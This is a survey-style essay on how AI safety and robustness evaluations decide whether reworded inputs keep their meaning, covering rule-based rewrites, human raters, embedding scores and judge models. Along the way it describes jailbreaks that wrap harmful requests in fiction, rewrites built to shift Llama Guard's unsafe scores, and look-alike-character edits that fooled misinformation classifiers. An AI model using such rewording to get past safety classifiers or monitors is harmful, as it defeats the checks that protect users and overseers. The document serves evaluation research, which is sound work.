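# Who decides which transformations preserve meaning in AI safety evaluations

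## What it means for a change to preserve meaning

In many AI safety evaluations, a tester changes the wording of a text in a way that ought not to matter and checks whether the system still treats it the same way. The deliberate change is a perturbation, and the resulting text is a rewrite. Researchers use such comparisons to measure how steadily a language model refuses dangerous requests, how consistent its answers are, and how easily a reworded text gets past an automatic filter. The comparison is informative only if the rewrite means the same as the original. The procedure that decides whether it does is the validity check.

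The harmless request "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" can be changed in several ways. A typo might turn "white" into "whtie". A paraphrase might be "What removes a red wine stain from white cloth?" A hypothetical framing might be "In my story a woman gets red wine out of a white shirt. How does she do it?" Which of these versions may a safety test treat as the same request?

Hardly anyone would deny that the version with a typo means the same as the original. The paraphrase is slightly looser, because the name of a product would answer it, while the original asks for a method. The story version asks for the same chemistry, but a novelist needs only a plausible answer, and a model could acceptably reply with a page of fiction. The difference matters little when the request is about a wine stain. If the request is for a poison instead, the story version becomes a familiar kind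 of jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Whether a model that answers has failed a safety test or helped a novelist then depends on whether the story version means the same as the direct request.

### The common form of the tests

Write x for the original text, f for the system, and T(x) for the permitted set, meaning all the rewrites of x that the tester treats as having the same meaning. The system passes if

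f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in T(x).

A flip is a case where the two sides differ. For a chatbot, f(x) is usually a decision extracted from the reply, such as "complied" or "refused". A monitor is a model or classifier that reads another system's inputs, outputs or reasoning and flags harmful ones, and its f(x) is the verdict. Jailbreak researchers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a perturbed input produces the failure they are looking for.

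Software engineers have long worked with the same form under the name of metamorphic testing. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that it suits programs for which nobody has an answer key. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication: if a stated relation holds between the inputs, then a stated relation should hold between the outputs. A tester who gets "neutral" for a sentence and "entailment" for its paraphrase knows that something is wrong without knowing which answer is right. This let Cho and colleagues run 561,267 tests without paying anyone to label the answers. But the results depend on the input relation, because whoever declares x′ a paraphrase of x supplies the only ground truth in the experiment.

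Work on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, started with images, where the permitted changes are easy to define. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, give the usual rule that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε, which is assumed to be too little to alter the correct class. Text has no equivalent limit, because readers notice even one replaced word, and that word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, changed the task in fifty programming problems by swapping pivotal words, such as "max" for "min". With the descriptive function name left in place, only 54% of the programs the models wrote reflected the change. A tester who had defined T(x) as "all one-word edits" would have scored the other 46% as robust.

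A test checks a sample of T(x), whereas a certificate proves that a model's decision is the same for every member of T(x), including those nobody has tried. Both results depend on T as much as on f.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings: the original, a paraphrase made by translating out of English and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe help with 14.9% of the requests in their original wording. Counting a request as a failure if any of the five wordings drew unsafe help raises the figure to 27.8%. Leaving out rewrites that a language model judged to have lost the original intent lowers it to 25.9%. All three figures come from the same model and the same replies,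 and they differ only because T differs.

The equation also misses some failures, whatever T is. A model that refuses everything satisfies it. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about ethical advice, where a model that gave generic, template-like answers would score as perfectly invariant without responding to the details of the case. Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 ready-made perturbations from IBM, swapped easily confused words such as "their" and "there" in multiple-choice questions. Around fifty answers changed on each model, but accuracy barely moved because the edit corrected about as many answers as it broke.

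### Content, label, intent and behaviour

"Same meaning" can stand for at least four things, and researchers do not always say which one they have in mind.

A rewrite preserves literal content if it states or asks the same thing as the original, whatever its style. It preserves the label if the correct answer or class for the task stays the same. In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) describe preserving semantics as a relation between the texts x and x′, and preserving the label as a relation between their correct answers y and y′. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to the end of a passage changes its content but not the correct answer to a question about it.

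A change can also preserve a text's meaning but alter its correct label. "Why did the king leave?" and "Wherefore did the king leave?" ask the same question, but if a classifier's job is to date the English, their correct labels are centuries apart. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) describes paraphrasing that keeps what a text says but changes its style so that nobody can verify who wrote it. This removes the evidence that a system for identifying authors needs to assign the correct label.

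Whether a change preserves the label also depends on how fine-grained the task's outputs are. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which they treat as a swap of synonyms. The sentences differ in meaning, but they get the same label if the only choices are positive, neutral and negative. Cho and colleagues warn that when the output is a score, even "great" and "superb" may deserve different numbers, while "tallest building" and "highest building" are safely interchangeable in a factual question.

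Most robustness benchmarks require only that the label stay the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines a perturbation as meaning-preserving when the expected answer stays the same and the rewrite still has the information needed to reach it. Under that definition, a single kind of perturbation changed the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases. The definition is sensible for exam questions with an answer key, but a request to a chatbot has no answer key, and much of safety work depends on a third sense of preserving meaning.

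Intent preservation means that the rewrite asks for the same thing, to the same end, as the original request. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *OpenSafeIntent* that prompts can share content but differ greatly in intent. They built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of a single task, and their human annotators agreed in every case that the three versions shared a topic. The right response still ranges from full help to a constrained answer or a refusal. A validity check that compared only topics would put all three versions in one permitted set, so a well-behaved model's refusal of the malicious one would be recorded as a flip.

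Zhou and colleagues take the opposite approach, holding the harmful intent fixed and varying the words, and they warn that a surface change can alter what the test measures without anyone noticing. An attacker who wraps a request in a story keeps the same intent, but however carefully the prompt is worded, a novelist might type the identical words with a different one. The tester knows the purpose of a test prompt from having written it, but the model has only the text.

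Meaning can be defined more cleanly for computer code. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) equates a program's semantics with its behaviour when it runs, so renaming a variable or turning a "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop preserves meaning by definition. Even this standard is hard to meet in practice. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) collected 39 published code transformations that were supposed to preserve behaviour, applied them to real functions and inspected the results by hand, finding errors in all but 16 of the transformations.

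A change can also preserve a program's behaviour while removing information. A function runs identically under any name, but readers use the name to work out what the function is for. When Ismailov and Asanova deleted 90% of the words in their problem descriptions, the models' median pass rate stayed above 85% if the descriptive function name remained, but fell to 65% if a neutral placeholder replaced it. With so few words left, the descriptive name was a large part of the models' evidence about the task.

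No single standard for preserving meaning fits every perturbation. Tran concedes this, writing that a character-level edit and a paraphrase preserve meaning "in different senses".

### False acceptance and false rejection

Once a tester has chosen a sense of "meaning", the validity check can make two kinds of error. Let M(x) be the set of rewrites that preserve the meaning of x in that sense. A false acceptance is a rewrite that the check passes even though its meaning has changed, so it is in T(x) but not in M(x). A false rejection is a rewrite that the check discards even though its meaning is intact, so it is in M(x) but not in T(x).

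In a test, a false acceptance can produce a failure that isn't real. One of the misspellings that Cho and colleagues generated turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", and a model could reasonably answer the two differently. They checked 967 apparent failures by hand and found that 62% were real. Faulty rewrites were the most common source of the false alarms. Repeating the test does not remove such errors and may make them look more reliable. Of the false alarms caused by faulty rewrites, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine failures. A false acceptance can also make a system look better than it is. The models that ignored the switch from "max" to "min" would have passed a test that wrongly treated that change as preserving meaning.

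False rejection produces missed failures, which are harder to notice because a discarded rewrite leaves no trace in the results. A tester can reread every flip and throw out the bad ones, but can't review the flips that discarded rewrites might have caused. Failures can also be missed because no one thought to generate the rewrite that would have exposed them.

It is often unclear which error has happened. Tran had a language model compare originals with rewrites, and the model tended to score added framing, such as a persona or an emotional appeal, as a changed message. The catalogue's own rule permits the same framings, so either the model is falsely rejecting them or the rule is falsely accepting them. The comparison used only six source texts, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the disagreement is real and concerns the sort of framing that jailbreaks use.

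Suppose a classifier gives x its correct label y, and a certificate covers a rewrite x′ whose correct label is a different one, y′. The certificate proves that f(x′) = f(x) = y, so it proves that the classifier is wrong about x′. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports experiments in which models were robust to changes large enough to alter the meaning of the input. After a false rejection, the certificate is still true, but it doesn't cover the rewrites in M(x) that T(x) leaves out, and an attacker can choose any of them.

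Wang and colleagues cite work on how often false acceptances occur. It found that a significant portion of the outputs of existing text perturbation methods either changed the label or left human raters strongly disagreeing about it. They also note that Morris and others called in 2020 for closer attention to validity.

### Who does the deciding

Validity checks come in four kinds, and each hands the decision to different people.

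Whoever writes the rule decides which changes count as harmless. Tran treats a perturbation as in scope if it is a natural change that a real user could make and it preserves the meaning. This includes look-alike letters from another alphabet, even though fraudsters use them for spoofing, but excludes invisible instructions. Another author could choose a different scope.

Human raters judge pairs of texts one at a time. They share the decision with whoever wrote their instructions, because raters can answer "is the answer still the same?" and "does this ask for the same thing?" differently for the same pair.

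An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a word or a text, so that similar texts tend to lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The makers of the embedding model decide, through their choice of training data and method, which texts end up near each other. The tester then picks the cutoff.

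A judge model is a language model that receives the original text, the changed text and a question about them. Its developers and whoever wrote the question share responsibility for its verdict.

Romanou and colleagues used all four methods in one study. Their rules kept typos out of equations. Three expert raters examined the riskiest perturbations, such as split words and deleted function words. Average cosine similarity, measured with an embedding model, was 0.962 for all perturbations except paraphrases. GPT-5, used as a judge, found five bad rewrites in 2,400, including some where an edit had broken up a phrase like "greater than". It agreed with the raters 94% of the time. These results are good evidence that the perturbations preserved the answers to exam questions. They carry over poorly to a request for a weapon reworded in a novelist's voice, because the raters and the judge were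 checking whether the answer key still applied.

The method used to check that rewrites preserve meaning affects how many score changes count as a monitor's errors. *D-Judge* (2026) rewrote chatbot replies to shift the score that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, gives for how unsafe a text is. It checked the rewrites with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Of the 64,994 rewrites that were meant to raise the score and passed the check, 61,379 raised it. How many of those increases are Llama Guard's errors depends on how many of the rewrites the entailment model wrongly passed.

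## Changes permitted by rule

When changes are permitted by rule, an author decides which ones count as harmless before any text is rewritten. A program then applies those changes, so every rewrite is valid by construction and nobody has to read it. IBM's perturber catalogue works this way. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that apply such rules to the programs that code models read.

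A short list of rules can permit a very large number of texts. If a table offers three substitutes for each of ten words in a sentence, it permits 4¹⁰ versions of that sentence, counting the original, which is a little over a million. An author who approves those thirty substitutions is claiming that every one of these versions preserves the sentence's meaning.

### Synonyms, typos and templates

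WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, is a common source of synonym rules. It groups "recommend" with "commend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion of something, and with "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) uses this word to show how a synonym table goes wrong. "Urge" can replace "recommend" when a travel agent recommends staying at home, but not when a film reviewer writes "I highly recommend it". A program that looks up "recommend" without working out its sense gets one list of synonyms for both senses, so it permits the swap in both sentences.

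Chiang and Lee measured how often this happens in PWWS, an attack that swaps in WordNet synonyms until a classifier's output changes. In 4,140 adversarial examples against a news topic classifier, PWWS had replaced 26,600 words. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense in use, while 75.4% belonged to some other sense of the word. These figures probably make the synonym table look worse than it is. An attack keeps the swaps that change the classifier's output, and bad swaps are more likely to do that. The word senses also came from an automatic tool, which makes mistakes. And a wrong word seldom changes the topic of a news story, so many of the rewrites may have kept their label. Still, the attack's 57.25% success rate mostly measures something other than sensitivity to synonyms. Human raters in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*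 (2021) also scored PWWS's substitutions lower in context than as isolated word pairs. A certificate that uses a synonym table as its permitted set also covers the table's bad entries.

Rules can also edit individual characters, which requires no dictionary. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a testing toolkit with a rule that swaps neighbouring letters, so that "thanks" becomes "thakns". Three commercial sentiment classifiers failed tests using this rule in 5.6% to 10.4% of cases. Readers can work out the intended word in most cases, but the rule can also change the meaning, as when "casual" becomes "causal".

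The toolkit's name for this kind of test is "invariance test". Another of its rules replaces place names. A tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba becomes one about Canada, and the sentiment should stay the same. Google's classifier failed 20.8% of these tests. The two tweets are about different flights, so the rule preserves the sentiment label but not the literal content. In the same toolkit's tests for detecting duplicate questions, two questions count as different if a place name is changed in one of them.

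Writing rules by hand takes imagination, so Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, had a program propose them. It translates a sentence out of English and back to get paraphrases, keeps the ones that change the model's answer, and generalises each difference into a search-and-replace rule. To judge whether a paraphrase x′ is equivalent to x, it computes

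S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)),

which compares how likely the translation models are to turn x into x′ with how likely they are to return x unchanged. A pair counts as equivalent above a cutoff that the researchers fitted to crowd workers' judgements. A rule survives if at least 90% of its rewrites are equivalent to their originals. "What" to "Which" fails, because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", but a narrower rule that makes the swap only before a noun passes.

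Ribeiro and colleagues report that experts who read the rules that survived the automatic filter accepted an average of 17.32 out of 20 for sentiment analysis, but only 8.69 out of 20 for questions about images. The filter was therefore a poor substitute for a human reader on the second task. However, a person can read twenty rules in a few minutes, while reading the thousands of rewrites those rules produce would take much longer.

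One accepted rule for sentiment analysis changes "is" to "was". "Ray Charles was legendary" is as positive as "Ray Charles is legendary", so a classifier that treats them differently has a fault. But a rule that works for one task can fail in another. CheckList has a test in which "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" and "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?" must count as different questions. Cho and colleagues gathered 191 relations between inputs and outputs from 44 papers, and their catalogue lists a change of tense twice, once for sentiment analysis, where the output should stay the same, and once for question answering, where it should differ. In their tests, they applied the version that expects the same output to question answering as well.

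Fixed programs carried out 15 of the 36 relations they tested. For the others, they asked a language model, Hermes 2, to paraphrase, misspell or otherwise edit the text, and did not formally check how well it did so. Hermes 2 produced the misspelling of "capital" as "apitpul". The author of such a rule specifies the intended change, but the rewrite's validity depends on how well the model follows the instruction.

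### What a rule can guarantee

Metamorphic testing began with ordinary software, where the relations can be exact. Asgari and colleagues use the example of a program that computes sines. Since sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, the program has an error if its results for the two inputs differ by more than rounding. Cho and colleagues note that a false alarm in this setting means someone stated the relation wrongly. With language, they write, a relation is more of a guideline, which different programmers can implement in different ways.

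Some rules for changing code have the same guarantee as the sine relation. One example is renaming a local variable, if the new name appears nowhere else in the program, every reference to the variable changes with it, and the program never inspects its own variable names. Each step of the original run then corresponds to a step of the renamed run, with the same values in memory under a different label. By induction on the number of steps, the two runs end the same way.

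Reordering the named fields in a JSON schema is another example. The schema specifies which fields a structured document must contain and what values they may take, and a document is acceptable if it satisfies every constraint. Because "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", listing the fields in a different order doesn't change which documents are acceptable. Order does matter where the schema specifies what the first, second and third items of an array must be.

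These proofs cover particular rules. No program can always decide correctly whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts two programs as equivalent only if, on every input, they return the same value or raise the same error, have the same outside effects, and either both halt or both run forever.

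Suppose a checker could decide whether any two programs are equivalent. For any program P and input w, let Q be a program that ignores its own input, runs P on w, discards the output, and then returns 0. Let Z be a program that returns 0 immediately. Q is equivalent to Z exactly when P halts on w, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program halts on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes.

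A tester can permit only rewrites produced by rules proved to preserve meaning. This wrongly rejects some valid rewrites, because no list of rules covers every equivalent program.

Such proofs can cover all programs at once because they start from the programming language's specification, which fixes what each construct does. English has no specification that fixes what a word contributes to every sentence, and swapping even near-perfect synonyms can make a true sentence false. Suppose that Ana, who is learning English, wonders whether all attorneys are lawyers. Replacing "attorneys" with "lawyers" gives "Ana wonders whether all lawyers are lawyers", which is false. A rule could exclude quotations, puns, and sentences about what people wonder or believe, but no one could prove that the list of exceptions was complete.

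### The 39 published transformations

A rule for changing code can be proved to preserve meaning, but a published rule may lack both a proof and a correct implementation. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, a paper from Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, reports finding this problem during an attempt to improve defect detectors, which are models that label a function as vulnerable or not vulnerable. The plan was to give a detector several equivalent versions of each function and combine its answers.

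The researchers found 94 transformations in 28 publications, 19 of which had shared their code. They kept the publications that implemented more than one transformation and whose rules applied to C or C++, the languages of their test data. This left four publications with 39 usable transformations. The researchers ran these on code from Devign, a collection of 27,318 functions from open-source projects, and inspected up to 20 results for each transformation. They discarded any transformation that changed the behaviour of even one inspected function. Twenty-three failed, including all of those from NatGen, one of the four publications.

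One faulty transformation moved a loop counter's declaration inside the loop, so the counter no longer existed for a second loop further down that used it. Another renamed variables without accounting for the assembly code in some C functions. The researchers suggest that the people who wrote these transformations missed such cases because they worked with different data. Other transformations were hard to transfer for reasons unrelated to correctness. Some were written to disguise a programmer's style and needed a second file to imitate, and some worked only on whole files.

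The 23 failures were failures of particular implementations on new data. Converting a "for" loop into a "while" loop is still sound even if one program does it badly. One bad result disqualified a transformation, so the count doesn't show what share of the rewrites was wrong. The check may also have been too lenient, because a transformation that goes wrong on one function in twenty has a 36% chance of passing twenty inspections.

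The 16 surviving transformations changed the detectors' answers in 49% of cases, almost equally often in each direction. Taking a majority vote across the rewrites lowered the accuracy of VulBERTa, the better of the two detectors, from 64.7% on the original functions to 51.4%. Always answering "not vulnerable" would have been right 54% of the time. The best combination the researchers tried used no rewrites and averaged the two detectors' probabilities for the original function. It reached 62.5%, still below VulBERTa alone.

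The researchers recommend a shared library of transformations with proofs of correctness. Mahmud and colleagues show how much care such a library would need. They tested coding agents on software repositories rewritten with 14 transformations of Python code. In a short function, a programmer can see everything a change affects, but in a repository the relevant code may be in another file. Swapping a + b for b + a is safe for numbers but not for strings, because it joins them in the opposite order. Rewriting a loop can introduce a call to a built-in function whose name the repository already uses for something else. Even adding a method that never runs can matter, because some programs inspect the list of their own methods. A single variant contains thousands of changes, so even a rare exception is likely to occur somewhere.

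Their program therefore skips any place where it cannot establish that the change is safe. To check this, they applied each transformation wherever it fitted in three projects, and none of the roughly 43,000 test outcomes changed. They call this "evidence rather than proof", because tests cover only some of a program's behaviour. With these rewrites, the share of issues the agents resolved fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark.

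### The case for and against rules

Rules take little effort to apply. In *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Rabin and Alipour (2020) used seven rules to turn about 2.1 million Java programs into 4.1 million rewrites, far more than any team of raters could read. Rules are also reproducible, since applying them to the same program with the same random choices gives the same rewrites.

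The greatest advantage of rules may be that other people can inspect them. One of Rabin and Alipour's seven transformations wraps code in a block that catches errors, and they acknowledge that this changes how the program handles errors. A reader who thinks this transformation doesn't belong on the list can ignore its results. In one of their experiments, a model that predicts a method's name from its code changed its prediction on 47% of the rewrites made this way. For the other six transformations, the figure ranged from 40% to 72%, so excluding the disputed rule doesn't change the conclusion that the model is fragile.

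The main objection to such a list is that readers may take "semantics-preserving" as a fact about the rewrites when it is the list author's judgement. Asgari and colleagues found that several studies add print statements to programs and count this as harmless, on the grounds that the extra output is irrelevant to the program's logic. Under Mahmud and colleagues' definition, extra output is an outside effect, so the same change would break equivalence. Counting the change as harmless is defensible if the task is to guess a function's name, but less so if another program reads the output. Asgari and colleagues urge researchers to release tools for validating their transformations and to report how often the transformed code compiles.

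Rules also leave out much of what people would write. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to reword questions about images to fool a model without changing the meaning. The workers' versions differed from the originals by an average of 18.1 characters, while those found by the researchers' program differed by 6.2. For film reviews, the averages were 43.3 and 9.0. A list of small substitutions would never turn "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" into "What removes a red wine stain from white cloth?"

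A list of permitted changes can also give a misleading result even if every change on it preserves meaning, because its author chooses which ones to include. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked ten developers to judge how natural rewrites of buggy Java programs were. The developers considered 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural; one unnatural rewrite renamed a variable from "val1" to "b5saeqw1". Only 52.4% of the inputs that exposed a lack of robustness in automatic repair tools came from natural rewrites, and leaving out the others changed how the tools compared with one another.

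Mahmud and colleagues deliberately included unnatural changes. Two of their rules add unused code containing words from the bug report, so that an agent searching for those words finds a decoy. When the researchers did not limit the number of files with decoys, the agents often noticed the tampering and restored the original code, which left nothing for the test to measure.

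## Human raters

A person can compare any two texts, including paraphrases that no rule was written to cover, so researchers tend to treat human judgement as the standard for the other validity checks. Collecting those judgements involves several steps, and the tester's choices at each step affect which rewrites pass.

### How a rating study works

The tester has to find raters and make sure they understand the task. Uppaal and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates to check the prompt sets in OpenSafeIntent, explained the task to them in person and had each fill in a spreadsheet independently. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used workers hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker labelled twenty ordinary examples, saw the right answer after each, and qualified by getting at least 85% right. Of the 100 people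 who tried each task, 70 qualified to judge the sentiment of film reviews, but only 33 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Raters may label the rewrite on its own, or compare it with the original and say whether the two mean the same. Labelling tests whether the rewrite keeps the original's label, while comparison tests whether it keeps the literal content. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) reports both kinds of check on TextFooler, an attack that replaces influential words with near neighbours in an embedding. Labels for the originals and the rewrites agreed 92% of the time for film reviews, and 85% when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the side-by-side check, raters chose between "similar", "ambiguous" and "dissimilar". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) warn in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural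 Language* that people may call two sentences similar just because they differ by a few words.

The tester then combines the votes. Suppose that a share p of all possible raters would give a rewrite its original label, and that the tester picks raters at random. The chance that the rewrite passes is

3p² − 2p³ if a majority of three raters is enough, and

5p⁴ − 4p⁵ if at least four of five must choose the original label.

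When 70% of readers would keep the label, the rewrite passes the first test 78% of the time and the second 53% of the time. When 30% would keep it, the figures are 22% and 3%. The second test is stricter, so it wrongly accepts fewer rewrites but wrongly rejects more.

Finally, the tester reports how far the raters agreed. Raw agreement can be high by chance if nearly every answer is "yes", so most studies use a kappa statistic:

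κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Here P_o is the share of rater pairs that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree if raters answered at random with the same overall frequencies. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly call values of 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 substantial.

Kappa can mislead when almost all the items belong to one class. *Membrane* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, describes three raters checking that 100 requests were harmless. Nobody saw harm in 97, and only one rater saw harm in each of the other three. Pairs of raters therefore agreed 98% of the time, but chance would give 98.02%, so kappa is about −0.01. Counting borderline ratings as harmful raises kappa to 0.56. Uppaal and colleagues expected mostly "yes" answers and used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently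 and would give 0.98 for *Membrane*'s 100 requests. None of these statistics measures whether the raters were right, because people who follow the same instructions can make the same mistake.

### What people removed from Adversarial GLUE

Adversarial GLUE is a benchmark built by attacking models on five standard language tasks. The rewrites from eight automatic attacks went through two automatic filters and then to five raters each. A rewrite entered the benchmark only if at least four raters gave it the same label and that label matched the original's.

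Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that around 90% of the rewrites either changed the meaning or misled the raters. On SST-2, the film review task, the overall filter rate was indeed between 86.6% and 90.7% for the five attacks that edit words. But most of the rejections happened before anyone read the rewrites:

| Reason for rejection (SST-2, average of five word-level attacks) | Share of all rewrites |
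|---|---|
| Did not also fool two other models | 61.5% |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 16.0% |
| Fewer than four of five raters agreed | 8.1% |
| Raters agreed on a different label | 3.9% |

The automatic filters removed about 77.6% of the rewrites, and people removed 12.0%. The largest group was rejected for fooling only one model, a criterion that doesn't test meaning, since such a rewrite may still mean exactly the same as the original.

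A fairer measure counts only the rewrites that people saw. About 22% of the rewrites reached them, and they rejected just over half of those. They rejected 63% of the rewrites from TextFooler but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which introduces typos. These figures don't apply to the attacks' unfiltered output. A rewrite whose meaning has changed is likely to change the answers of all three models, so the first filter may have raised the share of bad rewrites. The second filter probably lowered it by removing heavily edited texts.

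Some of the raters' rejections must also have been mistakes. On unedited film reviews, the qualified workers chose the right label 89.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, about 9% of unedited reviews would fail the four-out-of-five test. On one of the tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, individual accuracy was 80.4%, so about a quarter of the unedited examples would fail under the same assumption.

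The raters also approved some doubtful rewrites. In one task, a model must say whether two questions are equivalent. In one original pair, the first question asked whether a person can learn mixed martial arts at 26, the second asked the same about 24, and the correct label was "not equivalent". An attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?", so both questions now ask about the same age. The benchmark still counts "equivalent" as an error.

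After the filtering, agreement on film reviews rose from a kappa of 0.26 to 0.52, and Wang and colleagues cite such gains as evidence of quality. But a filter that discards every example on which raters disagree will raise kappa even if the remaining labels are no more accurate.

### A survey of 378 readers

Using unedited texts as a control can separate the effect of rewriting from ordinary rater error. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults about nine attacks that edit words in film and business reviews until a sentiment classifier changes its answer. Each participant read five rewrites mixed with five unrelated originals, labelled the sentiment of each text and guessed whether a computer had altered it. Each participant then compared four other rewrites with their originals.

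Participants gave the correct sentiment for 71.86% of the rewrites and 88.78% of the originals. They suspected that 60.33% of the rewrites and 21.43% of the originals had been altered. When asked whether a rewrite preserved the original's meaning, they gave an average score of 2.11 on a scale where 1 is "no", 2 "somehow", 3 "almost" and 4 "yes".

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the rewrites in a different class from the original. Since participants mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, the rewriting accounts for about 17 percentage points of that figure. The researchers sampled rewrites evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40%, so their averages may not match those for rewrites an attacker would produce.

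Accuracy varied greatly between attacks. Participants labelled only 55.4% of the rewrites from BAE and CLARE correctly, little better than guessing. Both attacks use a language model to find words that fit the context, and "terrible" fits "The food was ..." as well as "delicious" does. For four other attacks, including TextFooler at 85.9%, accuracy was not significantly lower than for the originals. One of the four, named Kuleshov after its first author, scored 86.8% for sentiment but only 2.09 for preserved meaning, because its rewrites mostly kept the label while changing much of the content.

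TextFooler's good result also depends on the task. *AdvExpander* (2020), which presents a rival attack, reports that when three workers voted on TextFooler's rewrites of question pairs, their majority label was correct for only 71.5% of the pairs. One rewrite changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer", a change that would hardly matter in a film review but can give two questions about a profession different meanings.

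### High similarity scores and changed facts

CheckThat! 2024, a research competition, used both an automatic score and human raters to judge meaning in the same texts. Six teams had to rewrite texts so that misinformation classifiers changed their answers while the meaning stayed the same. The organisers ranked the teams by multiplying three numbers for each rewrite: whether the classifier changed its answer, how similar the meaning was and how similar the spelling was (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). They measured similarity in meaning with BLEURT, a model that scores how close two texts are.

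The organisers then picked 100 successful rewrites from each team, all from the fact-checking task and against the same classifier. One competitor and one organiser judged each rewrite against its original, with the differences highlighted, and a third person resolved disagreements. The first two raters' kappa was 0.52.

| Team | Main kind of edit | Average automatic meaning score, same task and classifier | Share that kept the meaning, according to raters |
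|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.89 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, replaced words | 0.78 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | Words split by spaces, look-alike characters | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | Replaced words | 0.68 | 14% |
| OpenFact | Replaced, inserted or merged words | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Replaced or removed words | 0.84 | 7% |

OpenFact, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, came first in the automatic ranking and second to last with the raters, while SINAI came last in the automatic ranking and first with the raters. SINAI also had the highest meaning score and came last in the automatic ranking mainly because its edits seldom fooled the classifiers, which makes the gap between its two ranks less surprising. OpenFact's gap is harder to explain, and the disagreement among raters (a kappa of 0.52) is too small to account for it.

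Part of the explanation is that the two numbers measure different things. An average similarity of 0.82 doesn't imply that 82% of the rewrites keep their meaning. Every rewrite could score 0.82 and still contain a false statement.

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) offers two further reasons. BLEURT may be less sensitive than people to small changes that matter. It also scores long texts sentence by sentence and averages the results, whereas the raters judged each text as a whole. If five of six sentences are unchanged and score 1, and the altered one scores 0.4, the average is still 0.9. The organisers' instructions also made the raters stricter, because they gave a changed name, year or place as an example of changed meaning.

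When the team read a sample of its own edits, it found that about half had introduced false information, such as turning a professional athlete into a professional maid. Another quarter reversed a statement, so that "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack." Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning. Lewoniewski and colleagues point out that most of the meaning of a complete text survives when one sentence changes, but that is a weak defence in fact checking. A single sentence can decide whether the evidence supports a claim, so a classifier that changes its answer after the soundtrack edit may well be right.

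Automatic scores sometimes do better than this. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports that an automatic meaning score generally agreed with human judgements of rewrites made to fool sentiment classifiers. A few wrong details change the meaning of a restaurant review less than that of a factual claim.

### When raters disagree

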